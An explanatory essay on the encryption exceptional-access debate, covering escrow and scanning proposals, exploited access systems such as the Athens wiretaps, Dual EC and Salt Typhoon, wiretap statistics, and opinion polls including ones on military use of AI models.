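The first was for messaging. An app normally encrypts each message's symmetric key with the recipient's public key. To give the police access, it would also send a copy of the symmetric key encrypted with an escrow agent's public key. An investigator with a warrant would intercept the message and ask the agent to decrypt that copy.

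Key escrow would undo forward secrecy, the practice of using a fresh key for each exchange and deleting it immediately afterwards. A thief who breaks into a server today cannot decrypt what people sent last year, because the keys no longer exist. But an escrow agent's private key would open every message ever locked with it. Abelson and colleagues wrote that if the police want to look back one year, a year's worth of data is at risk. By the same logic, an agent who destroyed its keys every week would reduce the exposure but still put a week's messages at risk.

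They raised a second problem that barely existed in the days of Clipper. Many modern systems use one key both to encrypt a message and to prove that nobody has altered it. An escrow agent with that key could forge messages as well as read them. Designers could go back to separate keys, but that would double the computation and create new chances for mistakes.

In Abelson and colleagues' second scenario, police have seized a locked phone that its manufacturer can unlock with a special key. They acknowledged that this looks straightforward, since many corporations already hold spare keys to employees' devices. The difficulty is again scale, because a manufacturer would have to recognize genuine requests from thousands of agencies around the world and verify that each agency lawfully possessed the phone. If each country installed its own key in the phones sold there, the police could not open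 a foreign visitor's phone. If border guards installed keys on arrival, travelers would be exposed to anything else the guards installed.

The forward secrecy argument does not apply to files stored on a phone, because the phone has to keep the means of unlocking them so that its owner can read them later. This makes exceptional access easier to design for stored data than for messages, and later designers concentrated on stored data.

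Abelson and colleagues were harsher in 2015 than in 1997. They called the proposals "unworkable in practice" and told legislators to reject any that came without a concrete design. That advice is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with their verdict, because they could show serious problems in two plausible designs but not in every possible one.

### The National Academies' framework

In its 2018 study, a National Academies committee tried to make the argument more orderly by proposing eight questions for any plan. The first two ask how well the plan would give investigators the access they want and how it would affect security. The rest cover civil liberties, commerce, cost, existing law, other countries' reactions and oversight. The committee heard three proposals for access but was not asked to choose among them, and it made no recommendation for or against a mandate.

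It did reach one firm technical conclusion, that adding exceptional access "necessarily weakens" the security of encryption "to some degree." It added that the lack of access necessarily hampers investigations to some degree. How much security is lost, and whether the remaining security is acceptable, depend on the mechanism's details and who is using it.

Three of engineers' findings about exceptional access are demonstrated results rather than judgments, because they follow from the requirements, however competent the designers are. Any access mechanism adds complexity, and an attacker may be able to exploit the additional parts. A mechanism that works for many people depends on a key, database or control that is worth stealing. If a stored key can open old messages, those messages no longer have forward secrecy.

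Concluding that no acceptable design exists also requires an estimate of how much extra harm a design would cause and a judgment about how much harm is worth accepting for the sake of investigations. The committee found the added risk difficult to quantify. It could only speculate about how many criminals would switch to forbidden encryption and how many foreign customers would avoid American products. The judgment that no design is good enough still deserves weight, since many of the people who hold it have spent decades building and breaking secure systems. But the same eleven people signed both the 1997 and 2015 reports, so the two should not be counted as independent opinions.

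### Ray Ozzie's scheme for locked phones

Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, was one of the three people who presented designs to the committee. *Wired* described his scheme, Clear, in April 2018. It applies only to a phone that investigators physically have.

The manufacturer creates a pair of keys, puts the public key in its phones and locks the private key in a vault. Each phone encrypts its owner's passcode with the public key and stores the result. An investigator with a warrant makes the phone display the encrypted passcode and sends that code to the manufacturer. The manufacturer checks the warrant, decrypts the passcode in the vault and sends it back. Unlocking the phone this way permanently freezes it, so nobody can alter the evidence and an owner who gets the phone back can tell that somebody opened it.

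Ozzie's scheme avoids much of what the earlier reports criticized. A thief who stole the manufacturer's private key would still need each victim's phone, so the scheme could not support mass surveillance over the internet. It also involves no secret tapping and no loss of forward secrecy. Ozzie's best argument was that manufacturers already protect keys that are just as dangerous, the ones they use to sign software updates. Someone who stole those could install malicious software on millions of phones. He reasoned that if society trusts Apple to guard its signing keys, it can trust Apple to guard the access keys.

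Five cryptographers, including Blaze and Steven Bellovin, applied the committee's eight questions to Clear in *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework* (2018). Critics of the scheme objected to the comparison with signing keys because a company signs updates only occasionally, with a few trusted employees present, but would have to handle unlocking requests every day from police forces it did not know. Each request would be an opportunity for a bribe, a forged warrant or a mistake. The freezing feature would also depend on a secure chip inside the phone, and commercial phone-cracking firms had repeatedly found ways around such chips.

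These are good reasons to expect failures, but they are estimates of human and commercial behavior, not proofs, and designers can respond to them. Later in 2018, Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who also presented to the committee, published a design in which a phone gives up its passcode only after investigators have held it for a long period, such as three days. The delay makes this kind of access much less useful to a thief or a border guard in a hurry, but also less useful to police trying to stop an imminent attack.

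### GCHQ's silent participant

Messages remained the harder problem. In November 2018 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, technical directors at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*. They proposed leaving the encryption unchanged and adding the police to the conversation as a participant.

To send Bob an end-to-end encrypted message, Alice's phone needs his public key. It usually gets the key from the service provider, which keeps a directory of users and their devices. In a group chat, her phone encrypts the message so that every listed device can read it. Under the proposal, a provider that received a warrant would add an investigator's device to the list and stop the app from telling Alice and Bob. The conversation would still be end-to-end encrypted, but the investigator's device could read it too.

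Levy and Robinson compared secretly adding an investigator to a conversation with the crocodile clips that investigators once attached to telephone lines. The comparison has some merit, because no escrow agent would keep a store of keys, and the investigator would get only messages sent after joining, so earlier ones would keep their forward secrecy. Officials would also have to choose their targets, since a provider that secretly joined every conversation would have a good chance of being noticed. Levy and Robinson accepted that the state could not expect access every time, which was more than many officials had conceded.

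In May 2019, 47 organizations, companies and experts, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp, rejected the idea in an open letter. They argued that encryption protects a conversation only if the participants know who is in it, and that the proposal would require the app to give users false information. The code for hiding a participant would have to be in the app on everyone's phone, even if the provider used it against only a few people. A hacker or dishonest employee who gained control of it could also join conversations.

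Levy answered that the proposal was hypothetical and that he had meant it to start a discussion. The critics were right that it would create a concentrated target, but part of that target already existed because providers controlled their key directories. A corrupt or hacked provider could already have tried to add a false key. Security engineers regard that as a defect to repair, and in 2023 WhatsApp and Apple both introduced systems that help users' phones detect unexpected keys in the directory. To add a silent participant now, a company would have to disable or get around a protection that it advertises to its customers.

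### Scanning on the device

Client-side scanning examines content before encryption or after decryption, so it needs neither a spare key nor an extra participant. Apple's plan of August 2021 was the most developed design. Before uploading a photo to Apple's iCloud storage, an iPhone would compute its "perceptual hash", a short code meant to stay the same if someone resizes or slightly edits the picture. The phone would compare this code with an encrypted list of codes for known images of child sexual abuse. Neither the phone's owner nor Apple would learn the result until an account had about 30 matches. Apple's staff would then review the matches and report any real ones. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

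That October, fourteen researchers, ten of whom had signed the 1997 report, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*. They argued that client-side scanning searches everybody's device without a warrant or suspicion, and that a technical system can't be limited to one kind of content. The phone compares codes that don't reveal what they represent, so whoever controls the list of codes could add one for a political leaflet. Users could not check the list, because publishing it would help offenders and the codes are unreadable anyway. Offenders could alter pictures to avoid a match, and others could frame someone by sending them innocent pictures made to match.

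Apple replied that it would accept only codes supplied by child-safety organizations in at least two countries, and that it would refuse any government that asked for more. The two-country rule is a real technical obstacle to one state secretly adding codes, but a legal order could override Apple's promise to refuse. Apple later dropped the plan. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), Levy and Robinson wrote that they had found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many of the situations that would arise.

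Scanning on phones reports only material on the list, so unlike the earlier designs, it does not let investigators with a warrant read a particular person's old messages. A government that wanted both scanning and access to old messages would need a second mechanism.

AI assistants make the boundary between a phone and the outside world harder to locate. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI (2024)* groups assistants in messaging apps with lawful access because both expose data that encryption would otherwise have kept from outsiders. The comparison is limited because a user can knowingly invite an assistant into a conversation, whereas covert access is meant to be hidden from the user.

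### Europe's search for a design

The European Union has since tried to commission the concrete design that critics kept asking for. In June 2025 the European Commission announced a "Technology Roadmap on encryption" to identify lawful ways for police to access encrypted data while "safeguarding cybersecurity and fundamental rights." It planned an expert group drawn from law enforcement, cybersecurity, encryption, standards bodies and fundamental rights, with conclusions due by 2026. The document setting up the group gave it twelve months to deliver. In an earlier letter, EDRi's *Academics technologists and other experts call for a key role* (2025), academics and technologists had asked to take part in the work, and the June announcement did not settle whether they would.

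The plan grew out of recommendations on police access to data by an earlier group of officials and experts. An October review by Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), found the group's report well argued but written strictly from a law enforcement perspective. The reviewer complained that the report offered no concrete solutions and that the group was hoping for "a magic bullet." The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel was more sympathetic to the aim. He said in Help Net Security's *Why EU encryption policy needs technical and civil society input* that access with a warrant sounds very reasonable but is "a very hard problem to crack."

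Existing interception law requires telephone and internet companies to provide an interface for wiretaps, but with end-to-end encryption only ciphertext comes out of it. *Telekommunikationsüberwachung am Scheideweg* (Klauser, Albert and colleagues, 2025), a German article by lawyers and computer scientists, therefore examines whether the law can sensibly impose duties on the other companies involved, and if so how. In September 2026 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and Europol, the EU police agency, published *How emerging privacy technologies could reshape law enforcement*, which assesses AI and encrypted computing.

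Scanning has returned in negotiations over an EU law on child sexual abuse. By December 1, 2026, 594 researchers in 34 countries had signed *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026). They object that the latest proposal leaves open whether scanning could extend to end-to-end encrypted services. Their newest technical point concerns perceptual hashes, which are used to match known images. Recent research, including work on Microsoft's widely used PhotoDNA, has found these hashes considerably less precise and less secure than their developers claimed. According to the letter, attackers could exploit this to produce false accusations against hundreds of thousands of people. Apple's one-in-a-trillion figure was for accidental matches, so it gives little assurance about matches that attackers create deliberately.

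New images and grooming have nothing to be matched against, so a classifier has to detect them. The signatories know of no reliable system with an error rate below a few percent. Suppose people send a billion pictures a day through a service, 10,000 of them are illegal, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. Even if it caught every illegal picture, it would raise about ten million false alarms a day, or a thousand for each correct one. Requiring several matches before anyone looks would reduce that number but miss people who send a single illegal picture.

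The signatories support the European Parliament's position, which would allow scanning only of suspects whom a judicial authority has identified, and never of an entire service or region.

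## Access built for the state that others exploited

Engineers have warned since 1997 that any access system would contain something worth stealing. Outsiders have since proved them right in more than one country, although people who cite the best-known cases tend to understate how much they differ. In Athens, intruders used the wiretap feature itself, while in the United States other intruders broke into telephone companies by ordinary means and then reached the wiretap systems.

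### The Athens wiretaps

Vodafone's Greek network used telephone exchanges from the Swedish equipment maker Ericsson that came with the basic parts of a police wiretapping feature already installed. Vodafone had not bought the hardware, software and passwords needed to use the feature. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that a carrier had to pay Ericsson millions of dollars more for them.

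By August 2004, the month of the Athens Olympics, somebody had planted software in the exchanges to switch on the dormant feature. The software copied the calls of about 100 mobile phones to prepaid phones. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007), the targets included the prime minister, his defense and foreign ministers, top military and police officials, the Greek EU commissioner, activists and journalists. Investigators found the software in four exchanges. Vodafone had not bought the package that included the tools for managing and auditing wiretaps, so its staff had no record that would have revealed unauthorized taps.

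In January 2005 the intruders apparently updated their software, and some customers' text messages stopped arriving. Ericsson investigated the fault and found the hidden program in March, after at least seven months of tapping. Vodafone's chief executive ordered its removal at once. This stopped the eavesdropping, but it also warned the eavesdroppers and deprived the police of their best chance of tracing the prepaid phones. A Greek regulator later fined Vodafone €76 million.

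Greek investigators linked some of the phones to the American embassy, and in 2015 the authorities issued an arrest warrant for a former embassy official whom the press identified as a CIA officer. That makes American involvement a serious possibility, but no trial is known to have tested the evidence. Whoever did it, the case is the clearest example of what the engineers feared, because a feature built for police wiretaps endangered customers of a carrier that was not using it.

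### Dual EC and the Juniper firewalls

Encryption depends on random numbers because a key that an outsider can predict protects nothing. In 2006 NIST, the agency that had managed Clipper's escrow program, published a standard containing four random number generators. The NSA had designed one of them, Dual EC, which used two fixed constants, P and Q. The next year two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chose the constants could know a secret number linking them. Anyone who had that number and saw a little of the generator's output could predict the rest, including the keys a product made from it, so the number would in effect be an escrow key that users didn't know about.

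In 2013 The New York Times reported that classified memos among the Snowden documents appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the weakness. Reuters then reported that the agency had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly putting a flawed generator in its products. NIST withdrew the generator in 2014.

Richard George, a retired NSA cryptographer, rejects this account. In Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*, he says the agency chose P and Q at random and does not know how they are related. Nobody outside the agency can check that. The same article quotes an admission that the question at the time was whether the generator had a back door, when it should have been whether it could have one. The second question is the better one for a standard, and Shumow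 and Ferguson had shown by 2007 that the answer was yes. The leaked memos make it likely that the NSA built the weakness deliberately, but how many people's messages it read this way is unknown.

An outsider's use of Dual EC is better documented. Juniper Networks sold NetScreen firewalls, which companies and governments used to guard their networks and encrypt the links between their offices. The firewalls contained Dual EC with Juniper's own Q. In 2012 somebody altered the code. The cryptographer Matthew Green, who helped with the outside analysis, called the result "beyond belief" in *On Juniper backdoor* (2015). The intruders had replaced a few constants, including Q, without needing to add a back door. Whoever picked the new Q could decrypt traffic on the firewalls' encrypted links. Juniper had said in 2013 that a second generator masked Dual EC's output, but a programming error left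 that output unmasked.

Juniper found the change during a code review and announced it in December 2015, about three years after it was made. It has never said which customers were exposed, so the number of victims is unknown. The evidence about who was responsible is also weak. Reuters reported in 2020 that Juniper had told members of Congress that an unnamed national government was responsible, and a 2021 Bloomberg investigation, citing unnamed people, blamed a Chinese group. Reuters also reported that the NSA had told a senator's staff it had written a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but later said it could not find the document.

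Dual EC was very different from Clipper because it had no warrants, escrow agents or auditors, but the method used against Juniper could also work against key escrow. The intruders substituted their own key instead of stealing one, and most of Clipper's safeguards protected stored keys from theft. In principle, an intruder who can alter a product's code before it ships could do the same to any product that carries an escrow agent's public key, however well the agent guards the private key.

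NIST's standing suffered less from the affair than might have been expected. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) found that no credible alternative source of internationally trusted encryption standards had emerged.

### A suspicion that weakened

After Dual EC, people looked harder at the NSA's other contributions. The most important were the elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000, which are equations that allow calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. In 2023 the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda noted that these curves secure much of the web.

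Each curve came with a seed, a 160-bit string that is hashed to fix one of the equation's coefficients. The hash makes it impractical to choose a weak curve first and then find a seed that produces it. But the NSA supplied the seeds without explanation, and if it had known of a rare kind of weak curve, it could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician responsible, remembered generating the seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise," and amateurs tried for years to find the exact sentence.

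In October 2026, Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced that the company's Claude model had found the source of the seeds. They came from an ordinary random number generator, not from a sentence. The generator took its starting value from the computer's clock, on a handful of dates in 1997 and 1998. *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an employee gave the problem to an internal research version without mentioning the joke, and that the model took less than half an hour. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026) explains that its author, Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, rewrote the procedure and got the same seeds.

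The discovery matters because it limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. Daniel Bernstein, who had sued over the export rules, and Tanja Lange had described a way of planting a weak curve that needed about 70 bits of freedom, or 2^70 possible choices. Two years contain about 63 million seconds. Valsorda generously supposes that the NSA could have picked any of them, and then any of the first 16 suitable curves that each one produced:

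63 million × 16 ≈ 1 billion ≈ 2^30

That is about a trillion times too few. A deliberate back door would now require a flaw that is common enough to affect roughly one curve in a billion but that outside mathematicians have missed for more than 25 years. The procedure also yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. Valsorda's allowance of 16 curves is meant to account for this.

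Suspicion of the NIST curves held back their adoption, according to Cook (2026) in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. If so, the compromise of one standard, Dual EC, also kept some users away from a sound one.

### Export-grade encryption in 2015

The weak encryption that the export rules produced had never been secret. Many web servers and browsers kept supporting it after the rules changed in 2000 so they could still work with older software.

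In March 2015 researchers in France and at Microsoft disclosed a flaw they called FREAK. An attacker who could interfere with the connection between a browser and a website could make both fall back on an export-grade key, even though both supported strong ones. The export-grade keys were 512-bit keys for RSA, a public-key method that needs much longer keys than a symmetric cipher does. Breaking one took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. More than a third of the websites whose security certificates browsers trusted, including the NSA's public website, still accepted export-grade keys.

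In May, an overlapping group of researchers reported Logjam, a similar weakness in Diffie and Hellman's method for agreeing on a key. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. Many of them relied on the same 512-bit number, so after a week of preparatory calculations an attacker could break each connection in about a minute.

The flaws exposed users of several major browsers, including the ones on iPhones and many Android phones, potentially hundreds of millions of people. Nobody has published evidence that a criminal or a spy used either flaw before the browser makers fixed it, so there are no known victims or attackers.

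Software companies deserve some of the blame. They had fifteen years to delete the old code, and FREAK also depended on a programming error in the browser. But the code was there because of the export rules, and it exposed Americans along with the foreigners whose encryption the rules were meant to weaken.

### Salt Typhoon

A 1994 law requires US telephone carriers to have wiretap systems, which hold lists of the people the government is watching. Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, got into several of those systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025).

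The main official finding came on November 13, 2024, when the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that hackers tied to the Chinese government had taken three kinds of material from telecommunications companies: customers' call records, the private communications of a limited number of people who were mostly in government or politics, and some information covered by court-ordered law enforcement requests.

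The group breached at least nine American companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The Record's *Lawmakers introduce bill for voluntary telecom cyber rules after Salt Typhoon hacks* cites a reported 150 high-profile targets, among them Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's staff. The group also stole the call records of far more people, which show whom they called, when, for how long and from where. According to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024), an FBI official told reporters that most of these people were in the Washington area, but officials would not give a total.

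A list of wiretapped numbers may be more useful to a foreign intelligence service than the calls themselves, because it can show which of the service's spies the FBI has found and which it has missed. The Chinese agents who got into Google's database of surveillance targets would have had the same reason to want it.

The wiretap systems do not seem to have let the hackers in, though. Michael Machtinger, an FBI cyber official, said in February 2026 that the hackers got in through basic weaknesses, according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026). Without any wiretap systems, the group could probably still have stolen call records and listened to some calls. Only the theft of the list of wiretap targets depended on those systems. People who blame wiretap laws for the whole Salt Typhoon disaster are therefore claiming too much.

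Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, later said her staff had first spotted the group on federal networks, before anyone connected it with the carriers. By then it had been inside some carriers for a long time. The attribution is the firmest of any case here. In August 2025 the NSA and partner agencies linked overlapping activity to three named Chinese companies that serve China's army and Ministry of State Security. Much of the underlying evidence is classified, and China denies involvement.

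Officials have since described a larger campaign and weaker defenses. Machtinger estimated that it had affected more than 80 countries and called the threat "still very, very much ongoing." In August 2026 a bipartisan House report found that three Chinese state carriers had kept equipment and network links in the United States. The report tied these to the hack, according to *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026). *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese experts dismissed the accusation as lacking any factual basis.

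Then in November it emerged that CISA had withheld a warning for four years. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) describes a report the agency commissioned in 2022, which found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the national networks. Senator Ron Wyden says publishing it would have given Congress time to prevent the hacks, but that is hard to know. Two former officials told Gallagher the hackers did not get in through SS7, an old telephone signaling system that was among the weaknesses in the report. Congress might also have done nothing. Federal rules adopted after the hack would have made carriers improve their security, and Republican officials scrapped them about a year later.

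Intruders have also breached a government system that holds surveillance records. On February 17, 2026, the FBI began investigating unusual activity in an unclassified system that stores data on whom its surveillance targets call and who calls them. The intruders probably saw targets' phone numbers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026). The Justice Department classed the breach as a "major incident." China's involvement is suspected but has not been confirmed.

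### Why nobody can calculate the failure rate

These cases show that the danger is real, but they don't show how often such systems fail, because safe systems and undetected break-ins never make the news. Counting the undetected break-ins could greatly change the estimated failure rate.

Suppose there were 1,000 wiretap systems and intruders were known to have broken into ten of them over 20 years. Based on the known break-ins, the chance of one would be 0.05% per system per year, which many officials would accept. If only one break-in in twenty became known, the actual chance would be 1% per year, and intruders would get into about one system in five over 20 years.

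How these cases surfaced suggests that many break-ins could go unnoticed. Ericsson found the Athens software because text messages went missing, so a more careful intruder might never have been detected. Juniper shipped altered code for about three years before noticing.

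## What statistics and surveys say about the need for access

Supporters of access also lack data they need, because no one regularly counts how often encryption defeats an investigation that would otherwise have succeeded. The nearest official measure is an annual count of American wiretaps. For years critics of access favored this statistic, but it no longer helps their case much.

### The wiretap count

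A 1968 law requires the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts to report each year on the wiretaps that federal and state judges authorize in criminal cases. The office has tracked encryption since 2000. Through 2011, police encountered encryption in 109 wiretaps, and it never stopped them, according to The Verge Today's *Government wiretaps foiled by encryption for the first time*. In 2013, encryption stopped state police nine times, a record at the time, according to *Rising Use of Encryption Foiled the Cops a Record 9 Times* by the blogger Dissent (2014).

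In 2015, while the FBI was warning Congress about encryption, it prevented police from reading messages in only 11 of 4,148 wiretaps. The Intercept's *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* (2016) used these figures to rebut the government, which was fair at the time. But the number of federal wiretaps that encountered encryption rose from six in 2015 to 68 in 2016, a figure cited in EPIC's *FBI Overstated Number of Encrypted Devices it Could Not Access Last Year* (2018), and the totals have since grown much larger. The latest totals are in the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*.

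| Year | Taps authorized | Met encryption | Police could not decrypt | Share of all taps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 425 | 20% |
| 2024 | about 2,290 | 608 | 533 | 23% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28% |

The number of taps police could not decrypt rose more than fortyfold in ten years, while the overall number of taps fell by 58%. The dip in 2025 occurred because the 2024 total included a backlog of cases that the Drug Enforcement Administration had cleared. The share of federal taps that met encryption still rose, from about 27% to 34%. The 28% in the last row is probably too low, because prosecutors sent in no data on 329 of the 1,735 taps. Excluding those, the share is about 35%.

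A tap that police could not decrypt may still be useful. On a cell phone, it can pick up ordinary calls and texts along with messages nobody can read, and the published totals do not separate taps that yielded nothing from taps that missed part of the conversation. Police attributed 5,633 arrests to wiretaps in 2025, 3% more than the year before, from about a quarter fewer taps. Arrests are a rough measure, since one Florida circuit reported 869 of them. Convictions fell by 30%, though they often come years later. Still, it would be hard to argue from these figures that wiretaps have stopped working.

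The count also has large gaps. It leaves out foreign-intelligence surveillance, and it excludes locked phones held as evidence because it covers only intercepted communications. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder notes complaints from prosecutors and judges that the forms have overlapping categories and often arrive late or never, but calls the series the only regularly published account that does not rest on anecdotes.

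The most serious gap in the official figures is that they omit wiretaps investigators never request. In 2015, Amy Hess, a senior FBI official, said that agents do not pursue a tap when they expect a suspect to use encryption, according to The Intercept's *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* (2015). This probably does happen, but Hess had no count of such cases, and a Justice Department colleague conceded that officials had to give "the sense of a scale."

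The long fall in wiretaps is consistent with Hess's argument. But the average tap cost $92,963 in 2025, so the fall could also mean that detectives found easier ways to get the same evidence.

### The FBI's locked phones

In January 2018, FBI Director Christopher Wray told a conference that in the previous fiscal year the bureau had failed to get into 7,775 devices that it had legal authority to search. He said each was tied to "a specific subject, a specific defendant, a specific victim," as quoted in ABA Journal's *FBI overestimated the number of encrypted phones*.

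That May, The Washington Post reported that the real number was between 1,000 and 2,000, with an internal estimate near 1,200. If the estimate was right, Wray's figure was more than six times the actual number. *The FBI Said Phone Encryption Was Stymying It in Almost 8,000 Cases* (Meyer, 2018) reports that the FBI had discovered the problem about a month earlier. The bureau blamed programming errors. It had drawn on three databases and counted the same phones repeatedly, according to AppleInsider's *FBI reportedly inflated statistics on encrypted cellphone threat*, so the "specific" defendants and victims Wray cited were often counted more than once.

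About 1,200 locked phones would still be a real obstacle, and nothing published shows that anyone inflated the original figure on purpose. But the bureau had used that figure for seven months as its main evidence for changing the law, and apparently nobody checked it. Like the wiretap count, the corrected figure does not show how many of the affected investigations failed.

### Going dark, or more data than ever

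"Going dark" is the FBI's phrase for losing the ability to read what a court has authorized it to read. The argument for access is strongest for crimes that people plan in words. Records of who called whom can connect two suspects, but the messages themselves may be the only proof of what they intended. Criminals once had to seek out encryption and use it correctly, but ordinary phones and apps now turn it on by default, so even careless criminals have it.

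Opponents of exceptional access usually reply that police have never had so much information. In 2011 the law professor Peter Swire and his co-author Kenesa Ahmad called the period a "golden age for surveillance," citing location data, records of people's contacts and the many databases that companies keep. Police have also broken into encrypted networks. Europol reported in June 2023 that infiltrating EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, had given investigators about 115 million conversations and led to more than 6,500 arrests.

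Both accounts can be true because they use different baselines. The FBI compares what it gets from a suspect's phone with what it would get if the phone were not encrypted. Its critics compare police today with police in 1990, when many of the same conversations would have taken place in person and left no record. The critics' comparison is the better test of whether police are worse off overall, but it does not help a detective whose one important piece of evidence is a message nobody can open.

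To settle how much access would help, someone would have to take a random sample of investigations, including those in which agents decided not to seek a tap, and follow each to its end. For every locked phone or unreadable message, they would record whether police got in eventually, whether other evidence served as well, and whether the case failed. The benefit of a law requiring access would then be roughly:

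cases rescued = cases that encryption blocks × share with no adequate substitute × share of suspects who keep using products that comply

The last two terms strongly affect the result. If police lacked other good evidence in a quarter of the 486 taps of 2025, and half of those suspects would have switched to a foreign app, the law would have rescued about 61 cases. If police lacked such evidence in three-quarters of the taps, and only a tenth of those suspects would have switched, the law would have rescued about 328. These shares are invented, but the official statistics are consistent with either pair.

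Changes in popular products offer another way to measure the effect. In 2023 Britain's National Crime Agency estimated that it could lose 92% of the child-abuse referrals it received from Facebook Messenger if Meta introduced end-to-end encryption. Meta began making such encryption the default that December, so researchers could test the forecast by comparing referrals before and after the change. They could also compare the numbers of arrests and children protected, which matter more because a lost referral may have duplicated another or been no use to investigators.

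### Polls on encryption

Opinion polls cannot measure need. They measure what people say they would accept, and the answer depends heavily on how the pollster asks.

*Who Should Keep the Keys?* (Elmer-DeWitt, 1994) reported a Time/CNN poll of 1,000 Americans. Two-thirds thought it more important to protect the privacy of phone calls than to preserve police wiretaps, and 80% opposed the Clipper chip "when informed" about it. The article did not print what the pollster told respondents about the chip. The article itself compared the chip's back door to a master key for schoolchildren's padlocks, and anyone who heard that comparison first would probably have opposed the chip.

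In the week after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a Newsweek poll found 54% in favor of reducing encryption to help the FBI and CIA monitor suspected terrorists, and 39% against. McCullagh (2001), in *Clarification and exact wording of encryption poll question*, published the full question, which included a warning that the change might infringe on privacy and affect business. Given that warning, the majority support is hard to attribute to slanted wording, but the recent attacks may have increased it.

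The best-known polls date from February 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a phone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Polls taken in the same week ranged from a 40-point lead for the FBI to an 11-point lead for Apple.

- YouGov asked whether Apple should cooperate in unlocking a phone "that a judge has ordered Apple to help unlock," and gave none of Apple's reasons. The result was 63% to 23% for cooperating, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Whether Apple or FBI is winning the PR war* (2016).
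- Rasmussen told 1,000 likely voters that the phone belonged to a terrorist who had "committed the massacre," but also that Apple thought its customers' privacy was at stake. Half disagreed with Apple and 36% agreed, as reported in Rasmussen Reports' *Is Apple Right To Challenge The FBI?* (2016).
- Pew gave 1,002 adults one argument from each side, in random order. In Pew Research Center's *February 18-21, 2016 Omnibus Final Topline* (2016), 51% thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38% thought it should not.
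- Reuters/Ipsos described Apple's fears about hackers and future government demands, and gave no argument from the FBI. Of 1,284 adults, 46% agreed with Apple and 35% disagreed, according to Ipsos' *Apple and the FBI Topline* (2016).

Pew's question was the most balanced, but it wasn't quite accurate. As KPBS's *Poll* (2016) pointed out, the court had ordered Apple to help the FBI get past a feature that could erase the phone after ten wrong guesses, not to unlock the phone. The polls also differed in method as well as wording, since some pollsters telephoned people and others used online panels. By March, 42% of the 1,200 voters in a Wall Street Journal/NBC News poll were for cooperating and 47% were against, according to Fortune (2016).

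A person's answer to one question also reveals little about their general view. The Ipsos respondents backed Apple by 11 points, yet 46% agreed that the government should be able to look at data on Americans' phones to protect against terror threats, and 42% disagreed.

### Polls on control of AI models

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic prompted a similar burst of polling between February 25 and March 12, 2026. Groups with an interest in the subject sponsored three of the surveys. Morning Consult ran its *Flash Survey* (2026) for the think tank ITIF and the *National Tracking Poll* (2026) for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards. Data for Progress (2026) polled for the civil-liberties group Demand Progress. The other two were YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit* (2026), conducted with The Economist, and Change Research's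 *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

| Poll | Sample | Government should get its way | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | 2,200 adults | 12%: require the company to allow the uses | 41% negotiate limits; 16% ban the company from US business; 31% unsure |
| Change Research | 1,541 registered voters | 17%: military may use any important US technology | 42% company decides; 23% compromise |
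| YouGov | 1,563 adult citizens | 25%: military may use the tools as it wants | 44% companies may restrict use |
| Morning Consult | 1,976 adults | 29%: companies must give the military full access | 53% companies may restrict use |
| Data for Progress | 1,251 likely voters | 39%: government may compel unrestricted military access | 53% disagree |

Support for the government ranges from 12% to 39%. Advocacy groups commissioned the polls with both the lowest and the highest figures, so the sponsors' politics do not explain the spread. The answer choices probably explain more of it. Few people chose compulsion when they could choose negotiation or compromise. Data for Progress offered no middle option and began by mentioning the need to keep an advantage over China and Russia.

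Comparisons within a single survey are more reliable because the same people answered both questions. When Data for Progress changed the purpose from military operations to analyzing citizens' personal data, support for compelled access fell from 39% to 29% overall and from 55% to 40% among Republicans. In the Morning Consult survey for ITIF, 67% agreed in general that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits, even if the government wants to use their products differently. Support for such limits fell to 53% when the alternative was full access for national security.

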